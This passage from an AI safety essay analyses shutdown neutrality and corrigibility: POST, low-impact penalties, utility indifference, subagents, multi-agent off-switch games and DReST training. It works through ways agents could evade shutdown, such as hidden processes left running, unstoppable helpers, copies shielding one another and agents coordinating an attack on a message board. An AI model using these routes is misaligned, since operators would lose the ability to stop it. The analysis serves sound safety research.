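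A more general approach requires the agent to leave the world much as it would have been without the agent. Arbital and Conitzer apply this idea to agents whose goal is to be shut down. Arbital describes the risk that such an agent might create a helper that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure nobody ever reactivates the agent. Conitzer adds that an agent might delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make sure the shutdown succeeds, and argues that shutdown should be quick and graceful and have little effect on the world.

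Conitzer also suggests making a clean stop easy. The AI would work inside a deliberately weak enclosure, and any AI capable enough to break out would immediately find a simple, reliable shutdown button. An agent that wants to be shut down violates POST, because it prefers shorter trajectories, but making a clean stop easy could help with neutral agents too. If software could finish the half-converted batch for the agent, it wouldn't have to give up 0.2 units to leave the records in order. An easy clean stop wouldn't help with the automatic process, because an agent with whole-history preferences gains 9 units by setting that process up.

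*Low impact* considers ways to measure an agent's effect on the world. One is to compare the outcome of the agent's actions with the outcome if it had done nothing, and to subtract a penalty proportional to the distance between them. Suppose each unit produced in the example counts as one unit of distance, and the penalty is *c* per unit. At the shorter length, setting up the process is worth 10(1 − *c*) and ordinary work is worth 1 − *c*. If *c* is below 1, the agent still sets up the process. If *c* is above 1, it prefers to do no work. No value of *c* makes ordinary work its first choice, because the penalty scales the value of both kinds of work by the same factor.

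Applying the penalty only to effects after shutdown works better. At the shorter length, the process is worth 10 − 10*c*, compared with 1 for ordinary work, so the agent chooses ordinary work whenever *c* is above 0.9. The threshold is the same at the longer length. A penalty of 1 would also stop the agent from taking the shortcut, since 50 units of damage count as 50 units of distance. This improves on truncated preferences, under which the agent ignores late damage. But the agent would no longer send the invoice, because the penalty would cancel the payment.

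Developers could exempt desirable effects such as invoice payments. *Low impact* discusses the same problem with the pink cars. People should be able to notice that their cars are pink, but the paint shouldn't keep copying itself. Both effects are later consequences of finishing the task, and separating them seems to require judging which consequences are good. A low-impact rule was appealing because it would avoid such judgements. The page also suggests a less ambitious use of the measure, in which the system lists a plan's largest effects and operators decide which to allow. In the example, the operators would see a process due to run after shutdown and could reject it before the agent set it up.

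If an agent compares its options with doing nothing *from now on*, then once the process is running, it will count switching the process off as an effect and leaving it on as no effect. It has to compare them instead with a world in which it never acted. Even then, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out, an agent may count its effect as close to zero if another agent would have done the same thing in its place.

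### Carey and Everitt's conditions

Carey and Everitt take a different approach in *Human Control* and define safe shutdown by its value to the human. In their model, *H* = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, *S* = 0 means that the system and any subagents have shut down, and *U* is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent's behaviour is beneficial if the expected value of *U* is at least 0. It is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

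- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down. This must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact have made the request.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- Caution: if the system shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0.

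Carey and Everitt prove that any agent that meets these conditions is beneficial. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good. The agent therefore does at least as well for the human as it would by always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

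The caution condition covers effects after shutdown. Without it, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by arranging for a factory to flood unless it was there to run the pumps. A vigilant human then wouldn't ask it to shut down, because shutdown would be worse than letting it continue. A neutral agent won't give up anything to arrange this just to keep running, but it could create the same dependence as a by-product of its work.

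To test the conditions on the example, suppose the process is worth 10 units to the agent and −5 to the human, and has no off-switch. The human asks for shutdown after step one. If *S* covers only the agent, the agent obeys but the human is still left with −5, so the agent isn't cautious. If *S* also covers the process, the agent can't bring about *S* = 0, so it isn't obedient.

But an agent that had already done work worth 6 units to the human would leave the human with 1 unit in total. If *S* covered only the agent, the agent would now count as cautious even though the harmful process was still running. Caution limits the total harm, so an agent can use good work to offset the harm from a process it leaves running. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar gap in their treatment of manipulation, where an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power.

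A broad definition of *S* therefore provides better protection, and it also deals with changes of mind. Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive if, after a change in people's values and in how they respond, people would still do at least as well as under shutdown. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that keeps the human vigilant. Suppose people come to dislike a process they now like. If *S* covers the process, an agent that installed it without an off switch is obstructive, because people can no longer get the outcome in which everything has stopped. If *S* covers only the agent, shutting down the agent makes no difference to the process, so the loss of control doesn't count as obstruction.

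The scope of *S* also affects the training objectives that the paper compares. Under utility indifference, the agent receives a compensating reward if people request shutdown, so it plans as though they never will. In the longer version of the example, the agent compares 11 units without an off-switch to 10 with one, and leaves the switch out. Under causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent plans both for nobody requesting shutdown and for somebody requesting it, while ignoring its influence over which occurs. In the second case, it loses *k* units if *S* = 0 doesn't occur. If *S* covers the process, leaving out the switch yields 11 − *k* units and including it yields 10, so the agent includes the switch whenever *k* is above 1. If *S* covers only the agent, the switch again wastes a unit, so the agent leaves it out.

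Of these remedies, only this one gives the agent itself a reason to build the switch. It depends on the word "subagents" in the definition of *S*, and an automatic script that makes no decisions might not count as one. Successors that can choose and adapt are harder to stop than such a script. The full set of conditions is also hard to apply. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and developers who knew that function could build an agent to maximize it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating caution with methods that favour small or reversible effects, but developers would then again have to decide which effects should count.

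### When shutdown is complete

Carey and Everitt say that an agent should ideally "cease its influence on the world, and responsibly return control back to the user". These two aims can conflict. An agent that runs an electricity network can't return control responsibly without doing more work first, and that work also influences the world. Many effects also fade slowly, so there may be no clear moment at which influence ends.

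POST would provide no protection if trajectory-length were measured up to the moment when all the agent's influence has ended, even though this measure would cover scripts, machines and helpers at once. As *Low impact* points out, every action has tiny effects on everything in its future light cone, the region of space and time that light from it could reach. An agent's influence would therefore never end, so every trajectory would have the same length. POST would then permit preferences between any two trajectories, and the paperclip agent in Allow or Resist would resist shutdown.

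Ignoring influence below some threshold avoids that result, but the threshold is arbitrary. An effect that starts at 10 units and halves every day falls below 1 unit after four days and below 0.01 after ten. Any threshold also fails the control test, because a single lasting effect is enough to stop the agent from being neutral about any shutdown before that effect ends. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day, and on the first day it schedules a task that will have significant effects until day 100. Its trajectory lasts until day 100 whether people stop it after day 1 or it keeps working until day 90. The agent can therefore prefer to keep working, and would give up as much as 89 units to do so.

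Counting only foreseeable effects doesn't help much either, because length would then depend on what the agent could predict and might change when the agent learned something new. *Low impact* raises a related objection to measuring impact by foreseeable effects: an agent might be willing to release poison as long as it didn't know whom it would hurt.

It is better to define trajectory length separately from complete shutdown. The trajectory can end at a definite event, such as the arrival of the shutdown signal or the end of the agent's process. Shutdown could count as complete once the agent has stopped and people can stop anything it set going without its help. A process with an off-switch that the engineers know about would meet this standard immediately, even if it still had 9 units to produce. A hidden process would not meet it until it ran out. Machines that were still copying themselves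 would keep shutdown from being complete, but pink paint on a car would not, because it isn't doing anything. The standard doesn't cover harm that nobody can reverse, such as poison already in a river, so developers would have to prevent that in advance.

If meeting the standard takes work after the shutdown signal, the agent can exploit the time allowed for that work. When trajectory length is measured only up to the signal, an agent with preferences over whole histories can prefer a long clean-up to a short one, and may prolong it while continuing its ordinary work. A fixed limit helps, such as the ten seconds Docker allows between SIGTERM and SIGKILL, but ten seconds is far too short for an agent managing an electricity network.

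Where possible, developers can avoid clean-up by making the work safe to interrupt. The billing agent could convert customer records in small batches, using a database that either completes each batch or undoes it. An engineer could then kill the agent at any moment without leaving a customer's record half-converted, whatever the agent's preferences about what happens after shutdown.

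## Copies, subagents and many instances of one model

A conversion script that keeps running after an agent is shut down can't make decisions, but a helper agent can. A helper told to stop might finish its batch first, move to another machine or start helpers of its own. If an engineer stops the billing agent at 5 p.m. and its records helper works until 9 p.m., the billing agent's trajectory could end at either time, depending on whether its own shutdown or the helper's counts as the end.

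*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for an agent that accepts correction. The fourth is that programmers keep their ability to correct or shut down the system as it changes. This means that the agent may create new agents only if those agents also accept correction.

### Why indifference to the button doesn't extend to helpers

The 2015 paper shows that utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being shut down, fails the fourth requirement. The agent has one utility function for normal operation, *U*_N, and another that rewards shutting down, *U*_S. It takes an action *a*, and then someone either presses the button or doesn't. If someone does, the agent receives *U*_S plus a correction:

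*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*_S | pressed; *a*]

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button. The second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down, so its expected total is the same whether or not someone presses the button.

Soares and colleagues imagine this agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose that this feature lowers normal utility from 10 to 9.9, and that leaving it out lowers shutdown utility from 0 to −100. (The numbers are illustrative.)

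| | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the halting feature | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Leave it out | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out because the correction makes up for the 100 units it loses. The paper proves that the agent does this no matter how small the gain in normal utility or how large the loss in shutdown utility.

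A neutral agent that didn't care about runaway machinery would also leave the feature out, as with the off-switch in the previous section. But developers can train it to count runaway machinery as a loss of 100 at every trajectory-length. POST has no correction term to offset that loss, so the agent includes the feature. This is an advantage over utility indifference, although developers have to train in the right preference.

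Soares and colleagues leave open how much effort an agent should put into keeping its subagents controllable, but they reject "at all costs", because such an agent would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also mention an agent that makes an extra effort to ensure that a new subagent accepts correction, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself accepts it too. An ordinary agent has a selfish reason to make that effort, because it makes a button press less likely. A neutral agent doesn't have this reason, so neutrality removes one motive for good behaviour along with the motives for bad behaviour.

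### Treating uncontrollable helpers as a safety failure

Hudson (2024) argues in *Simplifying Corrigibility* that corrigibility, the usual name for accepting correction, should be defined without the fourth requirement. The argument depends on the idea of "anti-natural" properties, which a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly capture. Not resisting shutdown is anti-natural because an agent that ranks end states usually has a reason to keep running until it reaches a good one.

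Hudson groups creating uncontrollable agents with steering an asteroid into the Earth and starting a nuclear war. All three have disastrous or irreversible results, so a ranking that favours low-impact, reversible outcomes already counts against them. Hudson calls them failures of safe exploration and would address them by changing the agent's goal, while separate work deals with resistance to shutdown.

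Thornley cites this argument as a reason to concentrate on shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) has a similarly narrow focus and calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

If Hudson is right, trajectory length can be defined for the original agent alone, and the agent's preferences at each length can account for its helpers. That would make the definition much simpler. But a commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated a person in 2032. Hudson conceded that the tools for making an AI's actions low-impact and reversible don't exist yet, and said the plan is to develop them and use them in the short term.

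Helpers raise a similar difficulty. A helper that obeys stop orders and one that ignores them may leave the office server in the same state for weeks, but they differ in what would happen if someone tried to stop them. An agent can rank outcomes by this difference only if its developers have defined what makes a helper stoppable.

A large enough gain can outweigh an agent's preference for reversible outcomes. If the agent counts an unstoppable helper as a loss of 20 units, it will still start one that brings in 21 units more than a stoppable helper would. But if the agent lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths, no gain will create one. This is a reason to include helpers in the definition of trajectory length, if that can be done.

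### Copies, altered copies and hired helpers

Thornley accepts that new agents might resist shutdown and gives several reasons not to worry too much. An AI system is easy to copy because doing so only means copying a long list of parameters. A neutral agent that wants more workers can therefore copy itself, and exact copies will be neutral too.

Altered copies are harder to make. The agent would have to change the parameters to remove neutrality while preserving the copy's abilities, which would probably require training. It would then have its own alignment problem of getting the new agents to do what it wanted. People could also watch for this one activity, and train against it, more easily than they could guard against every form of resistance.

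Thornley also expects such attempts to be overt because, as in the earlier robot example, a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything for secrecy just to avoid shutdown.

These replies work best when an agent's only possible helpers are copies of itself. But the billing agent can also buy access to other companies' models. Suppose a copy of itself costs 1 unit a day and one of those models does the same work for 0.6. The other model is cheaper at every trajectory-length, so a neutral agent hires it. The agent now has a helper that nobody trained to be neutral, even though it hasn't altered any parameters or trained anything and isn't trying to avoid shutdown.

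Most such helpers would probably stop when asked. But at the 1.4% failure rate that Biyani and colleagues found in real coding sessions, an agent with 1,000 helpers could expect about 14 to keep working after a stop order.

Overtness is also less useful here. An agent that sends thousands of requests to other models every day doesn't need to hide the one that starts a helper, because an engineer is unlikely to notice it. As with the hidden process in the previous section, an agent with preferences over whole histories may also accept some loss to hide a helper that keeps working after the agent is shut down.

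Operators could limit the agent to approved helpers that people have tested for obedience. That would deal with other models the agent uses as helpers, but it would leave a problem with exact copies of the agent. Each copy is neutral about how long it runs itself. Whether it is also neutral about how long the other copies run depends on whether the definition counts the copies as one agent or several.

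### What counts as one agent

Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* argues that many ideas in AI safety rely on assumptions about individuality that come from human experience. For example, people don't ask whether Reinhold Messner's body or his mind reached the summit of Everest, because the two go together. The essay is named after a grove of around 47,000 aspen trees in Utah that are all one clone. Cutting down a single trunk there could count as either killing a tree or pruning one.

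The parts of an AI agent are easier to separate than a person's, because the weights, the running process and the notes can each survive without the others. The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. An engineer who wants to stop the billing agent must similarly decide what counts as the agent.

Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one AI. According to *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, the first question after an AI causes harm is which AI did it. This can be hard to answer because AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and swarm, and even today a "single" agent is often a group of instances running on several models. A court can answer the question after the harm, but applying POST requires an answer before the agent makes any choice.

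An agent's statements about its own identity aren't reliable. Language models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from the outputs of earlier models, and some have wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT. A definition should instead rely on something operators can check, such as a list of processes, an account or a cryptographic key.

*Human Control* models subagents as part of the system, so it can represent an agent that decides to obey a shutdown request but can't shut down because subagents it created earlier won't stop. But the model has only one shutdown request and one shutdown variable, so it can't represent a request to stop one subagent and leave the rest running. Operators of a large group of agents would often want to make such a request.

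### One length per instance

The cases in this and the next two subsections follow from the definitions of POST and Neutrality, but they are not published results.

A and B are exact copies of a neutral agent. Each makes 1 unit per step and cares about their combined total. A is certain to stop after step four. People want to stop B after step one, but A can give up 1 unit to protect B, which would then also run for four steps. If A lets B stop, the total is 4 + 1 = 5. If A protects B, it is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7.

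| What trajectory-length measures | If B stops | If A protects B | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long A runs | 4 | 4 | Protects B |
| The time until the last instance stops | 4 | 4 | Protects B |
| A list of how long A and B each run | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | Lets B stop |

The simplest definition gives each instance its own trajectory length. A's length is then 4 whatever happens to B, so A can prefer 7 units to 5, and would give up any amount below 3 units to protect B. This is still true if A's preferences ignore everything after its own shutdown, because B does all of its extra work while A is still running.

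B would not give anything up to protect itself, because it does not make sacrifices to change its own trajectory length. If an engineer tested each instance with its own off-switch, both would comply, but the test would not show whether they protected each other.

An agent's trajectory length also excludes the steps its successors take. Suppose agent A will shut down after step one or step two, and has preferences over whole histories. It can give up 1 unit to start a successor that obeys stop orders and will make 3 units before someone stops it. It can instead give up 2 units to start one that ignores stop orders and will make 10. At both lengths, the obedient successor adds 2 units overall and the disobedient one adds 8, so a neutral agent starts the disobedient one. Truncated preferences would remove this motive, provided that the successor does its work only after A has shut down.

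### One length for the whole group

Another option is to treat all the instances as one agent, whose trajectory ends when the last one stops. This closes the loophole that lets an agent end its trajectory by handing its work to a successor and stopping its own process.

It also works well when people want to stop everything. Suppose they plan to stop both A and B after step one, and the pair can give up 1 unit to make this less likely. If the last instance stops after step one, accepting the plan yields 2 units and resisting yields 1. If the last instance stops after step four, accepting yields 8 and resisting yields 7. Resisting yields less at both lengths, so neutral agents accept the plan.

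Partial shutdown is different because it can leave the group's length unchanged. In the original case, the last instance stops after step four whether or not B stops early. The group can therefore prefer 7 units to 5, and A protects B just as it did with separate lengths. The same applies to any stop that leaves at least one instance running for as long as before. If the billing agent has a small monitoring helper that always runs until the end of the month, people could stop everything else on the first day without changing the group's length, so the group would have a reason to resist those stops.

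The developer also has to decide which instances belong to the group. If it includes every instance of the same model, other customers' instances count too. Suppose the software firm stops all its instances after one day, but the developer keeps serving the model to other customers for a year. The group's trajectory length is then 365 days whatever the firm does. An agent that earns 1 unit a day for the firm would give up almost 364 units to avoid being stopped, even though the firm is trying to stop every instance it controls.

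The group could instead consist of the original agent and every agent it starts, directly or through its helpers. Other customers would then be irrelevant. But someone would have to keep a record of which agent started which, and the agents could have a stake in its contents. If two agents combined their notes to start a third, the third would belong to both groups. And if the original agent paid an outside service that used its own agents for the work, those agents might not belong to the group.

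### A list of lengths

The third definition lists how long each instance runs and treats two trajectories as the same length only if their whole lists match. POST is compatible with this definition because the argument for Neutrality uses lengths only to sort trajectories into classes. Thornley mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that similar conditions could apply wherever people want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. Under the third definition, each distinct list is one such context.

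Protecting B changes the list from (4, 1) to (4, 4), so A has no preference between the two results. To apply Neutrality, suppose that either list is possible whatever A does, and that trying to protect B only makes (4, 4) more likely. At (4, 1), A gets 5 units if it doesn't try and 4 if it does. At (4, 4), it gets 8 if it doesn't try and 7 if it does. Trying leaves A with one unit less in both cases, so a neutral agent lets B stop.

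Only this definition of the three keeps A from interfering, but it produces very many classes. Three instances with ten possible lengths each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible lists. With so many classes, Neutrality will often leave the agent's choice open, and the developers would have to choose suitable Neutrality+ weights for all 1,000.

The lists also cause a problem in training, much as very fine units of time do. In a group of three, an agent could always choose the longest possible run for itself and still have 100 different lists available, because the other two lengths could vary. It could therefore avoid the penalty for repetition without learning to be neutral about the length of its own run. Trainers could prevent this by counting repeats separately for each instance.

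Ignoring the order of the list would reduce the number of classes. Three interchangeable instances with ten possible lengths have only 220 unordered lists. But then two outcomes could fall in the same class even if people stopped different instances. Suppose A makes 1 unit per step and B makes 5, and people want to stop B after step one and A after step four. The total is 4 + 5 = 9. If the agents could get people to swap the two stops, the total would be 1 + 20 = 21. Both outcomes have the same unordered list, so the agents would be willing to give up almost 12 units to cause the swap, perhaps by making A look like the faulty one.

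The most serious problem with lists is that starting a helper changes the class. Suppose A runs for four steps, making 1 unit at each, and can give up 1 unit to start a helper that will run for three steps and make 3 units in total. The total is 3 + 3 = 6 with the helper and 4 without it. The user would want A to start the helper, and A would do so if each instance had a separate length.

With a list, A compares its options within each class. If no helper ends up running, A has 4 units if it didn't try to start one and 3 if it tried and failed. If a helper does run, A has 6 units if it started the helper itself and 7 if an engineer did. Trying is worse in both classes, so a neutral agent never tries to start a helper, however useful. This prevents unwanted successors, but it also makes the agent useless for any job that depends on delegating work.

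Thornley compares POST with Bader's view in population ethics, on which populations of the same size can be better or worse than one another but populations of different sizes are not comparable. The resemblance becomes very close with lists, because two groups with different numbers of agents always have different lists.

One possible fix is to list switches instead of instances. Operators would set up a fixed number of off-switches before the work began, and every instance, including any new helper, would have to run under one of them. The list would record when people used each switch. Starting a helper under an existing switch would leave the list unchanged, so the agent could prefer to start it. Blocking B's switch would change the list, so a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to do that. With two switches and ten possible times for each, there are only 100 possible lists, however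 many helpers there are.

This repair fails if the agent can move work from one switch to another. Suppose people use B's switch after step one. A can then give up 1 unit at step two to start a replacement, C, under its own switch. C works for steps three and four, so the total is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 instead of 5. A prefers to start C, and both switches still operate at the same times as before. A replacement may be what people want if they stopped B because its machine was faulty, but if they stopped B because its work was doing harm, A has undone the stop without touching a switch. Operators would need a separate rule that stopping B also suspends its task.

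### Agents that wait alone but not together

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study a related question in a different framework, building on the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent is unsure of the action's value to the human, *u*, and switching off is worth 0. Agrawal and colleagues call the agent corrigible if it considers waiting at least as good as each of the other two options.

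If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good, because the human will block the action if it is harmful. The paper also models human error, using a number β to measure it. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the agent is corrigible exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. With σ and β both equal to 1, these limits are −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects a value above 0.5 will act without asking the fallible human.

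Problems arise when there are two agents. In the paper's main example, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's are symmetrical.

| | The other system acts | The other system waits | The other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is best, so each system is corrigible when it is alone. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if one expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so it does better by acting too. Both acting is also stable, although each gets half of what it would if both waited.

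Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values and each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone. Both agents waiting is then the only stable outcome in which neither randomises, and the reasoning extends to any number of agents. But small departures from additivity can break the result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, below the limit of 0.5, so it waits when alone. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 whenever the other agent acts, and it no longer waits.

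The analysis doesn't show that neutral agents would fail together, because it takes corrigibility to mean waiting for approval, not being neutral about trajectory length. It also deals mainly with two agents that choose at the same time and have fixed beliefs. A simple extension of the case of A and B, again not a published result, shows that neutral agents can fail together.

Suppose two instances, A and B, each have their own trajectory length and preferences over whole histories, and people want to stop both after step one. At step one, each can give up 1 unit to protect the other. The table shows A's choice, assuming B will stop after step one unless A protects it.

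| | If A stops after step one | If A stops after step four |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't protect B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| A protects B | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

Protecting B is 2 units better at both of A's possible trajectory lengths, so a neutral A protects B. B reasons the same way and protects A. As a result, both are still running at step four. Neither has given up anything to prolong its own trajectory, so each would pass any test of whether it resists its own shutdown.

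Truncated preferences help only partly. If A stops after step one, it no longer counts B's later work, so protecting B yields 1 unit instead of 2. If A stops after step four, protecting B still yields 7 units instead of 5. Under Neutrality+, A protects B unless it gives the shorter length a weight of at least two-thirds. If the whole group has one length, or a list of lengths, neither instance gives up anything to prevent a complete shutdown.

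Another solution is to change what the instances care about. If each cared only about its own output, A would lose a unit by protecting B and gain nothing. Agrawal and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own setting, designers could encourage nearly additive values or reward agents for deferring to people. But A would still protect B if A needed B's results for its own work, and most teams of agents exist because their members need one another's results.

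In 2026, researchers began running experiments on whether language models protect other models from shutdown. The cases above suggest comparing how a model acts when it needs the other model's output for its task and when it doesn't. If it protects the other model only when it needs the output, it may simply be trying to finish its task, and clear instructions might be enough to stop it. If it protects the other model in both cases, there must be another explanation.

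### A group that nobody planned

Developers may not know in advance which agents will work together. METR's August 2026 report on the break-in at Hugging Face describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

A definition based on the evaluation's design would have treated these as 1,200 separate agents, each with its own length. Neutrality would then have given none of them a reason to let people stop the others. If the whole group had one length, people could have stopped all but one agent without changing it. If the group had a list of lengths, one per agent, even ten possible lengths per agent would give 10^1,200 classes.

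Defining the group by who communicates with whom doesn't work well either, because an agent could join a group, and change its own trajectory length, by posting a message. A single switch for the entire evaluation avoids this problem, since operators can define it without knowing how many agents there are or which ones are cooperating. But it would not let an engineer stop only the 700 attackers while the other 500 agents finish their work.

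## Episodes, sessions and agents that run indefinitely

The experiments that train agents to be neutral involve one agent, and a program ends its run after a set number of moves, so nobody has to decide which processes belong to the agent. A deployed agent may work in sessions that end for many reasons, or it may run for months with no planned end. What it learned about trajectory length in training may not apply in either case.

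### How training fixes length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in gridworlds, which are small grids of squares with walls and coins. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a four-move run and 3 in an eight-move run. A run continues until the move limit, even if the agent has collected a coin, and the end of the run represents shutdown.

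Each run is a "mini-episode", and 64 of them in the same gridworld make up a "meta-episode". In the *i*-th run of the series, the reward for a coin of value *c* is:

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

This scheme, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), is a fuller version of the λⁿ penalty for repeating a length, with λ set to 0.9 and *N* in place of *n*. Here *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. If the agent's first run was long, a second long run earns about 0.95 times the normal reward and a short one about 1.05 times. After ten long runs in a row, the multiplier is 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run and a perfect long run worth the same before the multiplier applies.

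The agent observes its position, which coins remain and whether the button is still there. It can't observe or remember the lengths of earlier runs, so it can't alternate between short and long runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under these conditions is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at whichever length the agent chooses.

They trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. The neutrality score measures how random the choice of length is, and its maximum in this gridworld is 1. The DReST agents scored 0.9945 on average. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, roughly the score of an agent that picks the same length 97% of the time. The usefulness score is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects for the length it chose. The DReST agents scored 0.900 and the ordinary agents 0.936. Both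 kinds of agent were about equally quick to learn to collect coins.

These agents stored their policies in tables. Cullen and colleagues (2026) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, their agents also came close to the maximum on both scores in gridworlds.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss, because it compares an agent only with the best run of the same length. In the main gridworld above, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects coins worth about 2.5 per run, while one that always presses the button collects 3. The loss has no upper limit, since the designer could put any number of coins within reach of the longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

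How much the objection matters depends on what the button represents. Losing the coins is necessary for safety if pressing the button means tampering with shutdown, but achieves nothing if pressing it means asking for more time that users would gladly grant. Neutrality treats the two cases alike, so if a session limit counts as shutdown, a neutral agent whose session is about to expire won't give up anything to request an extension.

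### Endings and cutoffs

Reinforcement-learning researchers already distinguish two ways for a run to stop. A simulated walking robot's run may stop because the robot falls over or because it reaches a limit set by the trainers, such as 1,000 steps. Programmers usually call the fall a termination and the timeout a truncation. Both words have other meanings in work on shutdown, so "ending" and "cutoff" are clearer here. No more reward is available after an ending, whereas an agent stopped by a cutoff could have received more if the trainers had let the run continue.

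*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that confusing a task's ending with a time-limit cutoff makes agents learn wrong value estimates. Methods such as Q-learning add the next reward to the discounted value of what follows. They should leave out that discounted value when the task ends, but keep it when a time limit cuts the episode off.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.9. The correct value is 10, since 1 + (0.9 × 10) = 10. If the software treats cutoffs as endings, it counts no reward after them, so an update at a cutoff gives a value of 1. If one update in ten comes from a cutoff, the estimate settles at about 5.3.

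One of Pardo and colleagues' experiments shows how this changes behaviour. A gridworld has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and a run lasts three steps. An agent that can't see the time and treats timeouts as endings always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't arrive in time. An agent that can see the remaining time stays put when both goals are too far away. An agent that treats timeouts as cutoffs learns to head for the goal worth 50. Staying put is right if the task itself lasts three steps, and heading for the larger goal is right if the time limit exists only for training.

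The same difference appears in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. When the robot could see how many of its 300 steps remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, although it would have fallen if the run had continued. When the software treated timeouts as cutoffs, the robot trained on runs of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from treating timeouts as cutoffs, especially in tasks where agents often reach the time limit. It notes that researchers often overlook this choice or fail to document it.

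In DReST training, the end of a run represents shutdown, so it must be treated as final. Thornley and colleagues' experiments used REINFORCE, which learns from complete runs and doesn't estimate what would have come next, so the issue didn't arise. More advanced methods, such as PPO and A2C, do make such estimates. Thornley and colleagues expect DReST to combine with them fairly smoothly, but developers would need to check how the software handles time limits. If it treated shutdown as a cutoff and estimated the reward that would have followed, the agent would learn to value work that it could do only after shutting down.

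Training an agent for long jobs would require some runs that end in shutdown and so have a definite length. Trainers would have to cut other runs off for practical reasons, before they had a length. They could leave these unfinished runs out of the count of repeated lengths and estimate the value of what would have followed. No published experiment on DReST appears to have tried this.

Events in ordinary deployments can be sorted in the same way:

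| Event | What usually follows | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes a task | Another task, or the process exits | An ending for the task, but not necessarily for the agent |
| A session reaches its time limit | A new session continues from saved notes | A cutoff |
| A session reaches its time limit and nobody continues the work | Nothing | An ending |
| The model's context fills up and the loop replaces it with a summary | The same loop carries on | A cutoff, with some loss of memory |

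Counting a finished task as shutdown would leave an agent with no preference for finishing sooner. Thornley and colleagues say that developers can train an agent to prefer finishing sooner by discounting later rewards as usual. This works in the gridworld because the run continues after the agent collects a coin, so collecting it early doesn't change the trajectory's length. But suppose the billing agent's process exits as soon as a repair is done, and this exit counts as shutdown. Finishing in three steps and finishing in nine then give trajectories of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them. It wouldn't pay 1 unit for a faster machine, even if the firm would pay 10.

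Treating a session limit as an ending can also encourage an agent to take the same shortcuts as one that counts nothing that happens after shutdown. If another session will continue the work, developers should treat the limit as a cutoff and shutdown as a separate event.

### Does every length have some probability?

A session limit also raises a problem for Thornley's claim that competent agents never rule out any trajectory-length completely, and so always choose between same-length lotteries.

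Thornley supports this claim with the example of an agent that thinks a certain trajectory length is possible if it takes one action but gives that length a probability of exactly zero if it takes another. If the agent takes the second action and updates its beliefs in the standard way, no later evidence can raise the probability above zero. The agent would also accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length occurred and gained nothing if it didn't. Thornley concludes that such an agent would not be competent.

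An example with a hard cap shows how much depends on the definition of trajectory length. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and can give up 1 unit to disable a timer that would otherwise shut it down after step five. If it disables the timer, it will probably shut down after step ten instead.

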